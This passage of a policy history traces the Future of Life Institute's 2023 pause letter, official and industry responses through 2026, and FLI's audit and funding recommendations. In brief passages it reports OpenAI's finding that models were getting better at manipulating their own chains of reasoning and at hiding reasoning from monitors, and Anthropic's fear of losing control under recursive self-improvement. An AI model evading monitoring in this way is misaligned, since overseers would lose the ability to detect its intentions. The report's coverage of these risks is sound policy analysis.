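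The case shows that scientists can stop voluntarily for about as long as FLI proposed, then start again under rules. But most of those biologists worked at universities on public grants. They risked being beaten to a discovery, and their funders could soon make grants conditional on following the rules. The AI laboratories of 2023 had private investors and were competing for customers, and no public funder had comparable power over them.

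Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, thought the letter had set back its own cause. He told Axios (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*) that the people who wrote the letter were "virtue signaling", as if only they cared about humanity, and had lost credibility with the developers whose help they needed. Hoffman was not neutral, since Inflection was building its own large models, but a voluntary pause depended on people in his position.

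### Official answers and public opinion

On 30 March 2023, the day after the letter became news, a reporter asked Karine Jean-Pierre, President Biden's press secretary, whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories wanted. According to the White House transcript, she replied that the administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* already addressed several of the letter's concerns, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way to coordinate federal policy. The reporter then drew laughter by reading out Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether it was crazy. Jean-Pierre again cited the comprehensive process, a phrase she used at least five times. She never said whether the administration supported a pause.

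Biden spoke about AI on 4 April, at a meeting with his council of science advisers. He does not mention the letter in the White House transcript of his remarks. He said that technology companies had a responsibility to make sure their products were safe "before making them public", and he asked Congress for privacy legislation and limits on advertising to children. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

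Biden's principle applies when a company releases a product, whereas FLI wanted to stop companies before training. Some of the dangers FLI had in mind can arise without a release. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a laboratory can lose control of one that it uses only internally. Testing before release is enough for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. Most of what the federal government did about AI in the following months also concerned testing and disclosure, and left companies free to train models.

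The Senate came closest to debating the pause on 16 May, when a Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer; and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who had signed the letter. Altman testified that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it. He thought FLI had framed the issue wrongly. He cared about audits, red-teaming and safety standards that a model had to pass, and he asked what laboratories should do after the six months. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical and preferred to prioritize regulation.

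Marcus told the senators that he supported the spirit of the letter more than its exact wording. He said FLI had asked for a halt only to systems beyond GPT-4 and had not opposed AI research in general. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, favored safeguards but worried about stopping outright, because the rest of the world would not wait and America's adversaries were moving ahead. Cory Booker, also a Democrat, said that no body existed that could enforce a pause, and he did not expect one to happen. Critics had raised both objections in the first week after the letter was published. Neither senator considered whether Congress could create a body to enforce a pause.

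The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington nonprofit, sought a halt under existing law. Its president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter. On 30 March it filed a complaint with the FTC accusing OpenAI of unfair and deceptive practices. The complaint argued that GPT-4 was biased, misleading and a risk to privacy and public safety, and asked the FTC to investigate and to stop further commercial releases. This was narrower than FLI's request, because it concerned one company and the sale of its products, but it went to an agency with enforcement powers. In July 2023 the press reported that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI over possible harm to consumers. The FTC did not order a halt, and OpenAI kept releasing new versions of GPT-4.

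The pause had more support among the public than among senators, though how much more depended on how the poll question was worded. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months and citing profound risks to society. It then asked whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported it. YouGov's introduction gave respondents a reason to support the pause but no reason to oppose it. Soon afterwards the research group Rethink Priorities asked about a pause in wording meant to be more neutral, and estimated that 51% of American adults supported it and 25% opposed it.

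In the two polls, roughly half to two-thirds of Americans said they supported a pause when pollsters described it to them. Neither poll asked what they would give up for it or which kinds of AI development they had in mind. In September, the Future of Life Institute's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* cited a survey by another advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute, in which Americans favored restricting AI development even at the risk that China would pull ahead. That question is closer to the real choice, but the AI Policy Institute campaigns for such restrictions.

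### What the laboratories did

OpenAI appeared to comply with the letter in one respect in 2023. At a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event in April, Altman said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He added that an early draft of the letter had wrongly claimed that it was. In May he told the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start training it within the next six months.

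Altman's assurance about GPT-5 still allowed OpenAI to train a model stronger than GPT-4 under another name, and the company released GPT-4 Turbo that November. He had also said in April that OpenAI was doing other work on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues FLI's letter had left out.

Some of that work turned out to be important. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that in mid-2023 an internal project called RLSlow produced the first results to convince his team that they could scale up the training of "reasoning models", which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. He and a colleague spent that night at the office trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than people in their lifetime. The results came during, or very close to, the six months FLI had proposed for the pause. Because the research was about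 getting more out of existing models, a limit on giant training runs would probably not have stopped it.

Google did not pause. At its developer conference in May 2023, it announced that it was training its next model, Gemini. It presented the largest version, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, in December. Training that version took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice GPT-4's compute. Nobody is known to have released a model clearly above GPT-4's compute between March and September 2023, but at least Google was training one.

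Developers later trained many models with more compute than GPT-4. Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries. Fourteen have higher estimates than GPT-4, and they come from seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Google, and the Chinese developers ByteDance and Zhipu AI. One of the fourteen, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch listed it, and GPT-4 Turbo's estimate is too close to GPT-4's to tell which used more compute. Another eight models, including o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate, though several of them very likely used more than GPT-4.

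| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 (announced) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 |
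| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 24 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 |

The two largest belong to xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, the year he signed the letter. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

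Epoch speculatively estimates that GPT-5 used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4. By the time GPT-5 was released, OpenAI was getting much of its progress from reasoning, which also uses more compute each time the model answers a question. FLI's measure of power was a good one for early 2023, but FLI would have needed a different one within about two years.

### From a pause to a prohibition

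After six months, FLI acknowledged that a pause had "never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. It still credited the letter with starting a public conversation about extinction. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told Axios that the British government's upcoming AI Safety Summit was now the best hope for slowing down. He considered the safety promises companies had made to the White House in July "not nearly up to the task" and hoped for American legislation in 2024.

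Aguirre also disputed the claim that China made any slowdown impossible. The Chinese government required companies to get approval before offering chatbots to the public, which in his view proved that a government could slow AI down if it wanted to. This does prove that a government can slow the release of products, but a company can keep training while it waits for approval, so the example is little evidence about the kind of pause FLI had proposed.

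On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that companies "have not paused. If anything they have sped up". By then he had given up on persuading them. He argued that the developers had shown they were committed mainly to speed and competitive advantage, and that lawmakers would have to impose safety from outside. He also criticized companies that promised to stop once their experiments became clearly dangerous, comparing this to braking when the front wheels are already over a cliff.

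Others continued to call for a pause. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded the campaign group PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and would allow the training of powerful general systems only if their safety can be guaranteed. Its members protested outside the British summit that November, and in thirteen countries before the next summit in Seoul in May 2024.

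FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, goes much further than a pause. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did people with little else in common, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist.

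The newer demand for a ban on superintelligence avoids two problems with the six-month pause. It has no expiry date, which removes the question of what happens after six months, and it lets companies build models better than today's as long as they stop short of superintelligence. But its limit is even vaguer. The pause used GPT-4 as its threshold, a real model that people could test, whereas nobody knows what training run would produce a superintelligence or how to tell beforehand. To enforce the ban, a government would still need a measurable criterion, such as compute or a test of dangerous abilities.

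FLI published a poll of 2,000 American adults with the statement, and 64% of them thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Because the figure combines two answers, it doesn't show how many people support a permanent ban. The condition in the first answer is also easy to agree with, since few people would ask for a dangerous system before it was shown to be safe.

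Congress has passed no law that pauses AI training. The best-known AI "moratorium" it has debated would instead have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop it.

### The companies reconsider

In 2026, the companies that had ignored the idea of a pause revived it. On 4 June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without people. The company reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code it added to its own software in May. Its engineers were each adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Anthropic did not think AI had reached recursive self-improvement or inevitably would, but it feared that small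 flaws in a model's behavior could grow as models built their successors, until people lost control.

Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to "have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, though some readers took the essay as a call for everyone to stop. It expected that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and it promised to research how such verification might work. FLI had used the same reasoning about a race in 2023, but it wanted the laboratories to stop at once, while Anthropic wanted a means of verification first.

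Anthropic was also more specific than FLI about what a pause requires. It said that several well-funded laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. FLI's letter had specified little beyond a trigger and a minimum length. Anthropic considered the problem harder than arms control because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips have many other uses, and whoever secretly continues could take the lead. Treaties on nuclear missiles had taken decades to prepare, and Anthropic did not believe there was that much time. It acknowledged that one laboratory could pause alone right away, but said this would mostly change which laboratory was ahead.

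In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026), Aguirre welcomed what he described as AI companies' recognition, "both publicly and privately", that a pause or slowdown in some kinds of development was crucial. He offered to work with anyone who agreed.

The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, was not persuaded. It had argued before that China, the United States and other powers would not trust each other enough to stop, would not let foreigners inspect their most advanced technology, and would have strong incentives to cheat. Even if inspectors caught a large country cheating, the others would have no way to make it comply. Better verification therefore would not solve the main problem of getting rival governments to commit at all. The group also objected that an effective pause would require worldwide surveillance of computing.

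This is probably the strongest argument against a global pause, though it is weaker than those who make it suppose. States have accepted intrusive inspections of their missiles when they feared an unrestrained race more than they feared the inspectors. It is uncertain whether governments will come to fear AI in that way, and verification research would be useful only if they did.

Others looked at Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that days before the essay, the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A company near the lead could profit from a freeze that stopped its rivals from advancing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, five days after the essay. The release was consistent with its conditions, since nobody else had stopped, but it shows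 that a conditional promise requires little of a company until the conditions are met.

The American government had acted in the same week, without going as far as a pause. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers of the most capable models can voluntarily give federal agencies confidential access for up to 30 days before a wider release. In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal would do this by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries.

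OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, went further than Anthropic in one respect. In his essay of 6 September, he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". By alignment he meant getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. OpenAI had relied on reading its models' chains of reasoning to catch bad intentions, but its tests showed that this was becoming less dependable. Models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing their reasoning down. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He said that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

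Pachocki saw one strong argument for quickly training much smarter models, because people would need them to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems. He also explained that OpenAI was directing its research toward recursive self-improvement because it knew no other way to stay at the frontier, and he did not announce a slowdown. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI reported alongside the essay that the number of experiments per researcher had reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

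By September 2026, senior people at two leading laboratories agreed with much of FLI's 2023 diagnosis, but each had a reason not to stop first. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who no longer believed they could safely slow the race on their own and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain all of them. Later that month, a group of heads of state issued a *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, responded that companies must immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement. No leading laboratory had paused by early December.

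## The April 2023 policy paper and how to judge its influence

On 12 April 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Policymaking in the Pause*, fourteen pages of advice to governments. FLI wanted governments to act "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call".

The letter and the paper each list seven measures, but the lists don't quite match.

| Policy paper, April 2023 | Closest measure in the letter, March 2023 |
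|---|---|
| 1. Require third-party audits and certification for certain AI systems | Auditing and certification |
| 2. Regulate access to computing power | Oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power |
| 3. Establish national AI agencies | Regulatory authorities dedicated to AI |
| 4. Establish liability for harm | Liability for harm that AI causes |
| 5. Prevent and track leaks of AI models | Watermarking to trace leaked models |
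| 6. Expand funding for technical safety research | Public funding for technical safety research |
| 7. Develop standards for AI-generated content and recommendations | Provenance and watermarking to tell real content from synthetic |
| None | Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption |

FLI dropped the letter's call for institutions to cope with disruption and gave no reason. It still warned in the paper's introduction that AI could destabilize labor markets and political institutions, but it offered no remedy. The letter had covered model leaks and synthetic content in a single measure, whereas FLI now gave leaks a separate recommendation. A few weeks earlier, someone had leaked LLaMA, a language model to which Meta had restricted access, and Meta still did not know who had done it.

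Under the seventh recommendation, FLI added two ideas that are not in the letter: companies should have to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and an AI system that gives advice should put the user's interests first. One of FLI's examples was a travel assistant that quietly favors one airline because the assistant's developer profits from the bookings.

Some measures were also stricter in the April paper than in the March letter. FLI had first wanted governments to track large pools of computing power, but it now wanted them to withhold that power until a developer had completed a risk assessment.

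The seven recommendations do not include the pause. FLI defended it in the introduction and conclusion, but drafted no legal text for a moratorium and named no agency to enforce one. It conceded that the program "may not be fully achievable within a six month window", and argued that a pause would at least keep the technology from advancing while governments worked, although that helps only for as long as the pause lasts.

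Little in the paper was new, and FLI wrote that the recommendations "largely reflect a broader consensus among AI policy experts". It took its plan for a national agency from the economist Anton Korinek, who had published it in 2021, and suggested basing the audits on the EU's draft AI Act. It cited a proposal by Yonadav Shavit at Harvard for limits on training that governments could enforce through chips. So if one of these ideas appears in a later American law, lawmakers may have got it from FLI or from FLI's sources.

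### FLI takes the program to Washington

On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorsed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had not written the statement, but used the occasion to publish a new list of demands, *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023). The list was more ambitious than the April paper. FLI wanted treaties modeled on those for nuclear and biological weapons, an international agency, and a ban on openly publishing the most powerful models unless they met strict safety requirements. It also asked for licensing. The April paper had proposed that accredited auditors certify a system before release, while the May plan would require the developer of a very capable system to get official approval, as a drug company does. The list did not include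 liability, watermarking or research funding.

Two months later a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on principles for regulating AI. Aguirre (2023), in *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, asked Congress for "legal and technical mechanisms" that would let the federal government impose an immediate pause. The April paper had not included such mechanisms, and Aguirre did not draft them either.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, attended the Senate's second AI Insight Forum on 24 October 2023. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, and three other senators (Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young) ran the series of forums to prepare the Senate for legislation. The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* counts Tegmark as one of 23 invited experts. Another was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an outspoken opponent of slowing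 AI down, whom the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists first among the guests.

Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, addressed the day's subject, innovation, by arguing that weak regulation can ruin an industry. His example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which he blamed on poor training and safety procedures. After the accident, the United States authorized no new nuclear plants for over 30 years. He asked for independent audits and licenses, registration of large hardware purchases and training runs, a central federal authority, liability for developers, and more money for safety research. He explained the call for a pause but did not ask the senators to enact one. Instead, he wanted the government to refuse licenses for "uncontrollable" AI, by which he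 meant systems that far exceed people at virtually all mental tasks, until it had adequate protocols to control them.

The next day FLI and Encode Justice, a youth movement of nearly 900 members, published a joint letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023). They sent it to eight members of Congress, including the four senators behind the forums. The two groups backed a licensing system similar to one that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed in September. They wanted independent evaluators to look for bias and manipulation as well as catastrophic risks, and they rejected the "false choice" between present and future harms, partly to answer the charge of distraction.

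More than 150 experts took part in the forums, according to the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, which the four senators published in May 2024. FLI's invitation is therefore evidence only that the senators wanted to hear from it. In its reply of 17 June, *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), FLI praised the senators' grasp of the subject but complained that they had mostly asked committees to consider matters further. It feared that this would delay legislation until too late, and made its own recommendations in nine areas, from liability to autonomous weapons. By then FLI was endorsing particular bills, such as one to require labels on AI-generated content, and the recommendations in the paper's summary did not include a pause.

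FLI moved further toward ordinary legislative work in November 2024, when it signed the SIIA's *Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024) alongside nine other groups and the SIIA itself, a trade association of software companies. They asked Congress to finish the bipartisan AI bills that its committees had already approved. Within twenty months FLI had gone from demanding a moratorium to supporting pending bills, though it called for a prohibition again in its 2025 superintelligence statement.

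### What the lobbying records show

Lobbying firms must report regularly to Congress on their work for each client. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute*, which draws on these reports, shows that FLI had lobbyists before the letter. They worked on bills funding the federal science agencies for fiscal years 2021 to 2024, and on bills that led to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which supports chip factories and research. One of them, Tony Samp, had been a senior policy adviser to Heinrich, who later helped run the Insight Forums. Another registration in the database covers AI policy in general. The records do not show which provisions FLI asked for or whether it got them.

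The law firm Dentons reported about $450,000 in total in lobbying work for FLI through March 2026, according to Congress.wiki, a site that compiles lobbying data. That total is only about 0.35% of the almost $130 million that Bloomberg Government found Washington lobbyists received for AI work in a single year, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. Another firm, BG Advocacy, registered to lobby for FLI in February 2026.

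The companies also had far more lobbyists. The consumer group Public Citizen calculated in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* that corporations and their trade groups had hired 85% of those who lobbied on AI in 2023. The US Chamber of Commerce alone had 81 lobbyists and Microsoft had 60. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* describes the main goal of most AI lobbyists as persuading Washington that fears of AI are overblown. But some companies wanted certain rules. Henshall (2024) reported in *TIME* that many companies sounded cooperative in public while asking for permissive or voluntary rules in private.

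Lobbying money is a crude measure of influence, since FLI's letter reached senators through newspapers and hearings without a lobbyist. The figures still make it unlikely that FLI won any detailed provision by out-lobbying the industry. When government adopted something close to what FLI wanted, the industry had usually accepted it or wanted it too, or officials had decided to overrule the industry.

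### Four documents of 2023

The recommendations could have surfaced in many places in Washington, but four federal documents from 2023 cover most of the same ground.

The earliest is a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on information policy. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), announced on 11 April, contains 34 questions about how audits, assessments and certificates could show that an AI system is trustworthy. The consultation placed no duty on anybody, but NTIA planned to draw on the answers in a report. It had received roughly 1,447 comments by mid-June (NTIA, 2023).

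On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September. The first seven promised, among other things, to test models internally and externally before release, protect the parameters of unreleased models, develop ways to mark AI-generated content and research AI's risks to society. Most of this applied only to future models more powerful than any already on the market. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulations covered much the same issues, but the White House had no power to punish a company that broke them. *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (Brakel, 2023) asked the American government to monitor the companies closely and to "fast-track binding legislation".

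Blumenthal and Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Judiciary subcommittee that had questioned Sam Altman in May, released their framework on 8 September. This short outline for a law proposed an independent body to license advanced models, legal liability for AI companies, export controls, transparency rules, and protections for consumers and children. Such a framework has less standing than a bill because it gives Congress no text to vote on.

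President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. It was by far the broadest of the four, with instructions to dozens of federal agencies on safety, civil rights, privacy, workers, competition and the government's own use of AI. Most of the instructions were to write guidance, study a problem or propose a rule. But Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial production for national defense, to require companies to report on the largest training runs.

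Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend or rescind anything that conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. Revocation ended the order's instructions but did not automatically withdraw guidance that agencies had already published.

### A test of influence

FLI has made large claims for its work. According to Brakel, the letter "sparked United States Senate hearings". FLI's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) credits the organization's policy team with having "shaped crucial AI governance frameworks" in the EU and the United States. FLI was more careful in September 2023, when it listed hearings, White House meetings and a stronger EU draft as things that had happened since the letter. Events that followed the letter were not necessarily caused by it, and every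 campaign group has reasons to overlook the difference.

Four kinds of evidence help to tell them apart. The simplest is the order of dates, because officials cannot have borrowed from a paper that did not yet exist. If the dates fit, borrowing was possible, but this alone does not show that it happened.

Shared wording can be stronger evidence, depending on how unusual it is. Suppose that 80% of officials who had read FLI's paper would propose audits, as would 70% of those who had not. Finding audits in a government document then multiplies the odds of influence by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1. If 10% of the paper's readers but only 0.1% of other officials would include a particular detail, finding that detail multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.001, or 100. These percentages are invented, but they show why a match on an unusual detail, such as FLI's request that 25% of a national research resource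 go to safety, would be much stronger evidence than a match on a general topic such as liability.

A citation of FLI would be good evidence that officials had at least seen its work. The lack of a citation means almost nothing in a statute or executive order, since these rarely credit campaign groups. It means more when an agency footnotes its sources, because the agency had an obvious place to name FLI.

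Others were asking for the same thing, including companies, academics, foreign governments and politicians. Orrick's *Congressional Democrats urge White House to make AI principles mandatory* (2023) reports that more than two dozen Democrats in Congress wrote to Biden on 12 October 2023, asking him to make the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* binding in his coming order. Other organizations were also worried about catastrophic risks. One of them, Open Philanthropy, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, according to Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). A fellow in a senator's office had better access than FLI did. Open Philanthropy had once given FLI grants, but its fellows could have recommended audits or licenses without FLI's paper.

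The letter may have done more to change what Congress talked about than to supply it with proposals. *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (Lenhart, 2023) lists bills from 2021 and 2022 that would have addressed risks from generative AI. The major shift Lenhart saw in 2023 was in how people in Congress framed the risks, which they began to describe as "near-term" and "existential." FLI can reasonably claim some credit for that change, as can the scientists and executives who signed the extinction statement in May.

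The NTIA consultation resembles FLI's first recommendation and came out at almost the same time, but NTIA cannot have taken anything from FLI's paper, which is dated 12 April. An official signed the consultation on 7 April, and NTIA gives 11 April as its publication date, although it did not appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, until 13 April.

The letter, by contrast, had been public for nine days when the official signed. NTIA's footnotes give the dates on which its staff looked up many of their online sources. Most of those dates fall in January and early February 2023, and the latest is 2 April. The staff had evidently done most of the research before anyone outside FLI's circle saw the letter, though they could still have made changes afterwards.

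FLI and NTIA both used the word "ecosystem", but it was already common among specialists, and both probably picked it up from them. FLI's letter asked for "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem", and NTIA wrote repeatedly of an "AI accountability ecosystem" and an "AI assurance ecosystem". NTIA cites a roadmap to an "effective AI assurance ecosystem" that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, published in December 2021. It also cites two academic papers from 2022 with "audit ecosystem" or "auditing ecosystem" in their titles.

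None of NTIA's 84 footnotes refers to FLI. They cite legal scholars, computer scientists, Microsoft, the EU's draft AI Act, and a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The oldest academic proposal for audits they cite is from 2014, by the law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale. FLI and NTIA both relied on the EU draft and on NIST's risk framework, which is enough to explain why they arrived at similar ideas.

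FLI therefore gets no credit for the consultation's contents. The letter's publicity may have encouraged officials to release the consultation sooner, but the test can't detect that kind of pressure because it would not show in the text. FLI could still have influenced what NTIA did with the answers, which would have to be judged from the later report.

### Public money for safety research

FLI's sixth recommendation was a large increase in public funding for research on making AI safe. FLI argued that private companies underinvest in such research, and compared nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with about 100 people working full time on AI safety. The comparison is rough, because the investment went to AI companies of every kind, and FLI admitted in a footnote that 100, a figure from *TIME*, was probably too low. FLI knew of a much higher count, but it included everybody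 at organizations that did any safety work.

The economic argument is more convincing than the ratio. A company that discovers and publishes a way to make models safer also helps its competitors, and people outside the company would suffer much of the harm from an accident. For both reasons, economists would expect even well-meaning companies to do too little of this research. FLI also pointed out that several leading developers had recently cut or closed their "responsible AI" teams.

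Governments were already funding AI research, but FLI thought they spent too much of the money on narrow applications. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, had set up AI institutes in many disciplines, but FLI said none specifically studied the large-scale risks of powerful systems. FLI recommended new funding for alignment, robustness (reliable behavior in unexpected circumstances) and interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers).

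Academics could not afford large models to study. In January 2023, a congressionally mandated task force recommended a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and software for researchers, at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years. FLI asked that at least 25% of the resources of any such national laboratory go to technical safety projects. A 25% share of the task force's estimate would have been about $650 million.

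Nothing on that scale followed. The NSF did fund safety research in 2023 through Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program it funded jointly with Open Philanthropy. The program offered up to $20 million, and the NSF announced a first round of $10.9 million in grants at the end of October. FLI's paper could not have prompted the program, because the NSF had invited applications in February, before even the letter. FLI did not mention the program in its paper, although the program was the clearest example of what FLI wanted.

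On 4 May 2023, the NSF also announced $140 million for seven more AI institutes, including one devoted to trustworthy AI. That was three weeks after FLI's paper, but the NSF takes many months to choose institutes, so this selection too was under way before the paper came out.

Biden's executive order directed the NSF to start a pilot of the research resource. The pilot opened in January 2024 with computing power from government agencies and technology companies, and safe and trustworthy AI was an early priority. The task force is the obvious source of the idea for the resource. A bill to make the resource permanent, the CREATE AI Act, cleared committees in both chambers in 2024, but neither chamber passed it before the session ended.

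Congress provided a little direct funding in March 2024, when it allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the AI Safety Institute, a new body for testing advanced models. Public Knowledge's *NIST Funding Letter on AI Safety* records an appeal by several groups to the Senate's appropriators to grant NIST's request for additional funds. FLI could have influenced the funding because its lobbyists had worked for years on the bills that fund NIST and the NSF, but it is impossible to say whether they made a difference without knowing what they asked for.

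FLI kept asking for funding, but the details of its requests changed. In 2023, Brakel suggested that governments consider an international laboratory modeled on CERN, the European center for particle physics, and wanted academics to have enough computing power to study large models. Tegmark told the Senate that the money should also pay for better tests of dangerous abilities. In the summary of its 2024 reply to the Senate roadmap, FLI asked for secure model-testing facilities within the national research resource but did not include the 25% share.

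The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The administration's *AI Action Plan*, published the following month, recommended federal investment in the interpretability, control and robustness of AI systems, which are close to FLI's three areas. The plan may matter more than the order Trump revoked, but it appropriated no money. Federal budget reports do not separate AI safety research from other AI research, so total federal spending on it is hard to establish. The known programs are small even compared with private charity. FLI's grants to other charities in 2025, for safety research and other purposes, came to more than twice the NSF's first round of safety grants.

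## Third-party audits and certification

The first of seven recommendations in the Future of Life Institute's April 2023 paper would have required outside auditors to approve certain AI systems before their developers could release them. It covered general-purpose models, models trained on large amounts of compute, and systems whose intended use was likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Meeting any one of these criteria was enough, so GPT-4 and a bank's credit-scoring program would both have needed an audit.

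Auditors would test each system for a range of risks, including possible weaponization and "unethical behaviors". FLI cited OpenAI's own account of GPT-4's dangers on weaponization and, on unethical behavior, MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that researchers had released six days earlier to measure how often a model seeks power, harms others or breaks ethical rules. An accredited auditor would grant or refuse a certificate, and a developer could not deploy the system without one. To get it, the developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks, disclose any remaining risks "deemed tolerable", and have procedures for limiting the harm.

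FLI did not explain who would decide whether a risk was tolerable, or what made a measure appropriate. Its certification test was easier to pass than the letter's standard of "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", because a system with known dangers could still be certified. That made the test more practical, but it left auditors to make the hardest judgment without a rule to follow.

FLI based the scheme on the conformity assessment in the EU's draft AI Act. Under the draft, a company selling a "high-risk" system, such as software for hiring or lending, had to check it against technical standards before putting it on the market, and again after any substantial change. FLI noted that the draft required an independent assessor "in some cases". These were mainly remote biometric identification and products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside approval. Most companies could do the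 assessment themselves. FLI wanted independent assessors to be used far more often.

The United States had nothing comparable. FLI complained that under NIST's voluntary risk framework, organizations could "simply 'accept' the risks that they create for society". The complaint is fair, since the harm from a risk a company accepts would often fall on others. FLI's certificate would also have allowed some risks, but the company would no longer have judged them alone.

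In September 2023 the Future of Life Institute added some of the missing detail, recommending that auditors test for dangerous capabilities, controllability and ethical alignment, and that governments prohibit the release of any system that failed. A later improvement that significantly changed a model's abilities would require a new assessment, and deployment would end at once if the model behaved in an unacceptably dangerous way.

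### How an auditor would examine a frontier model

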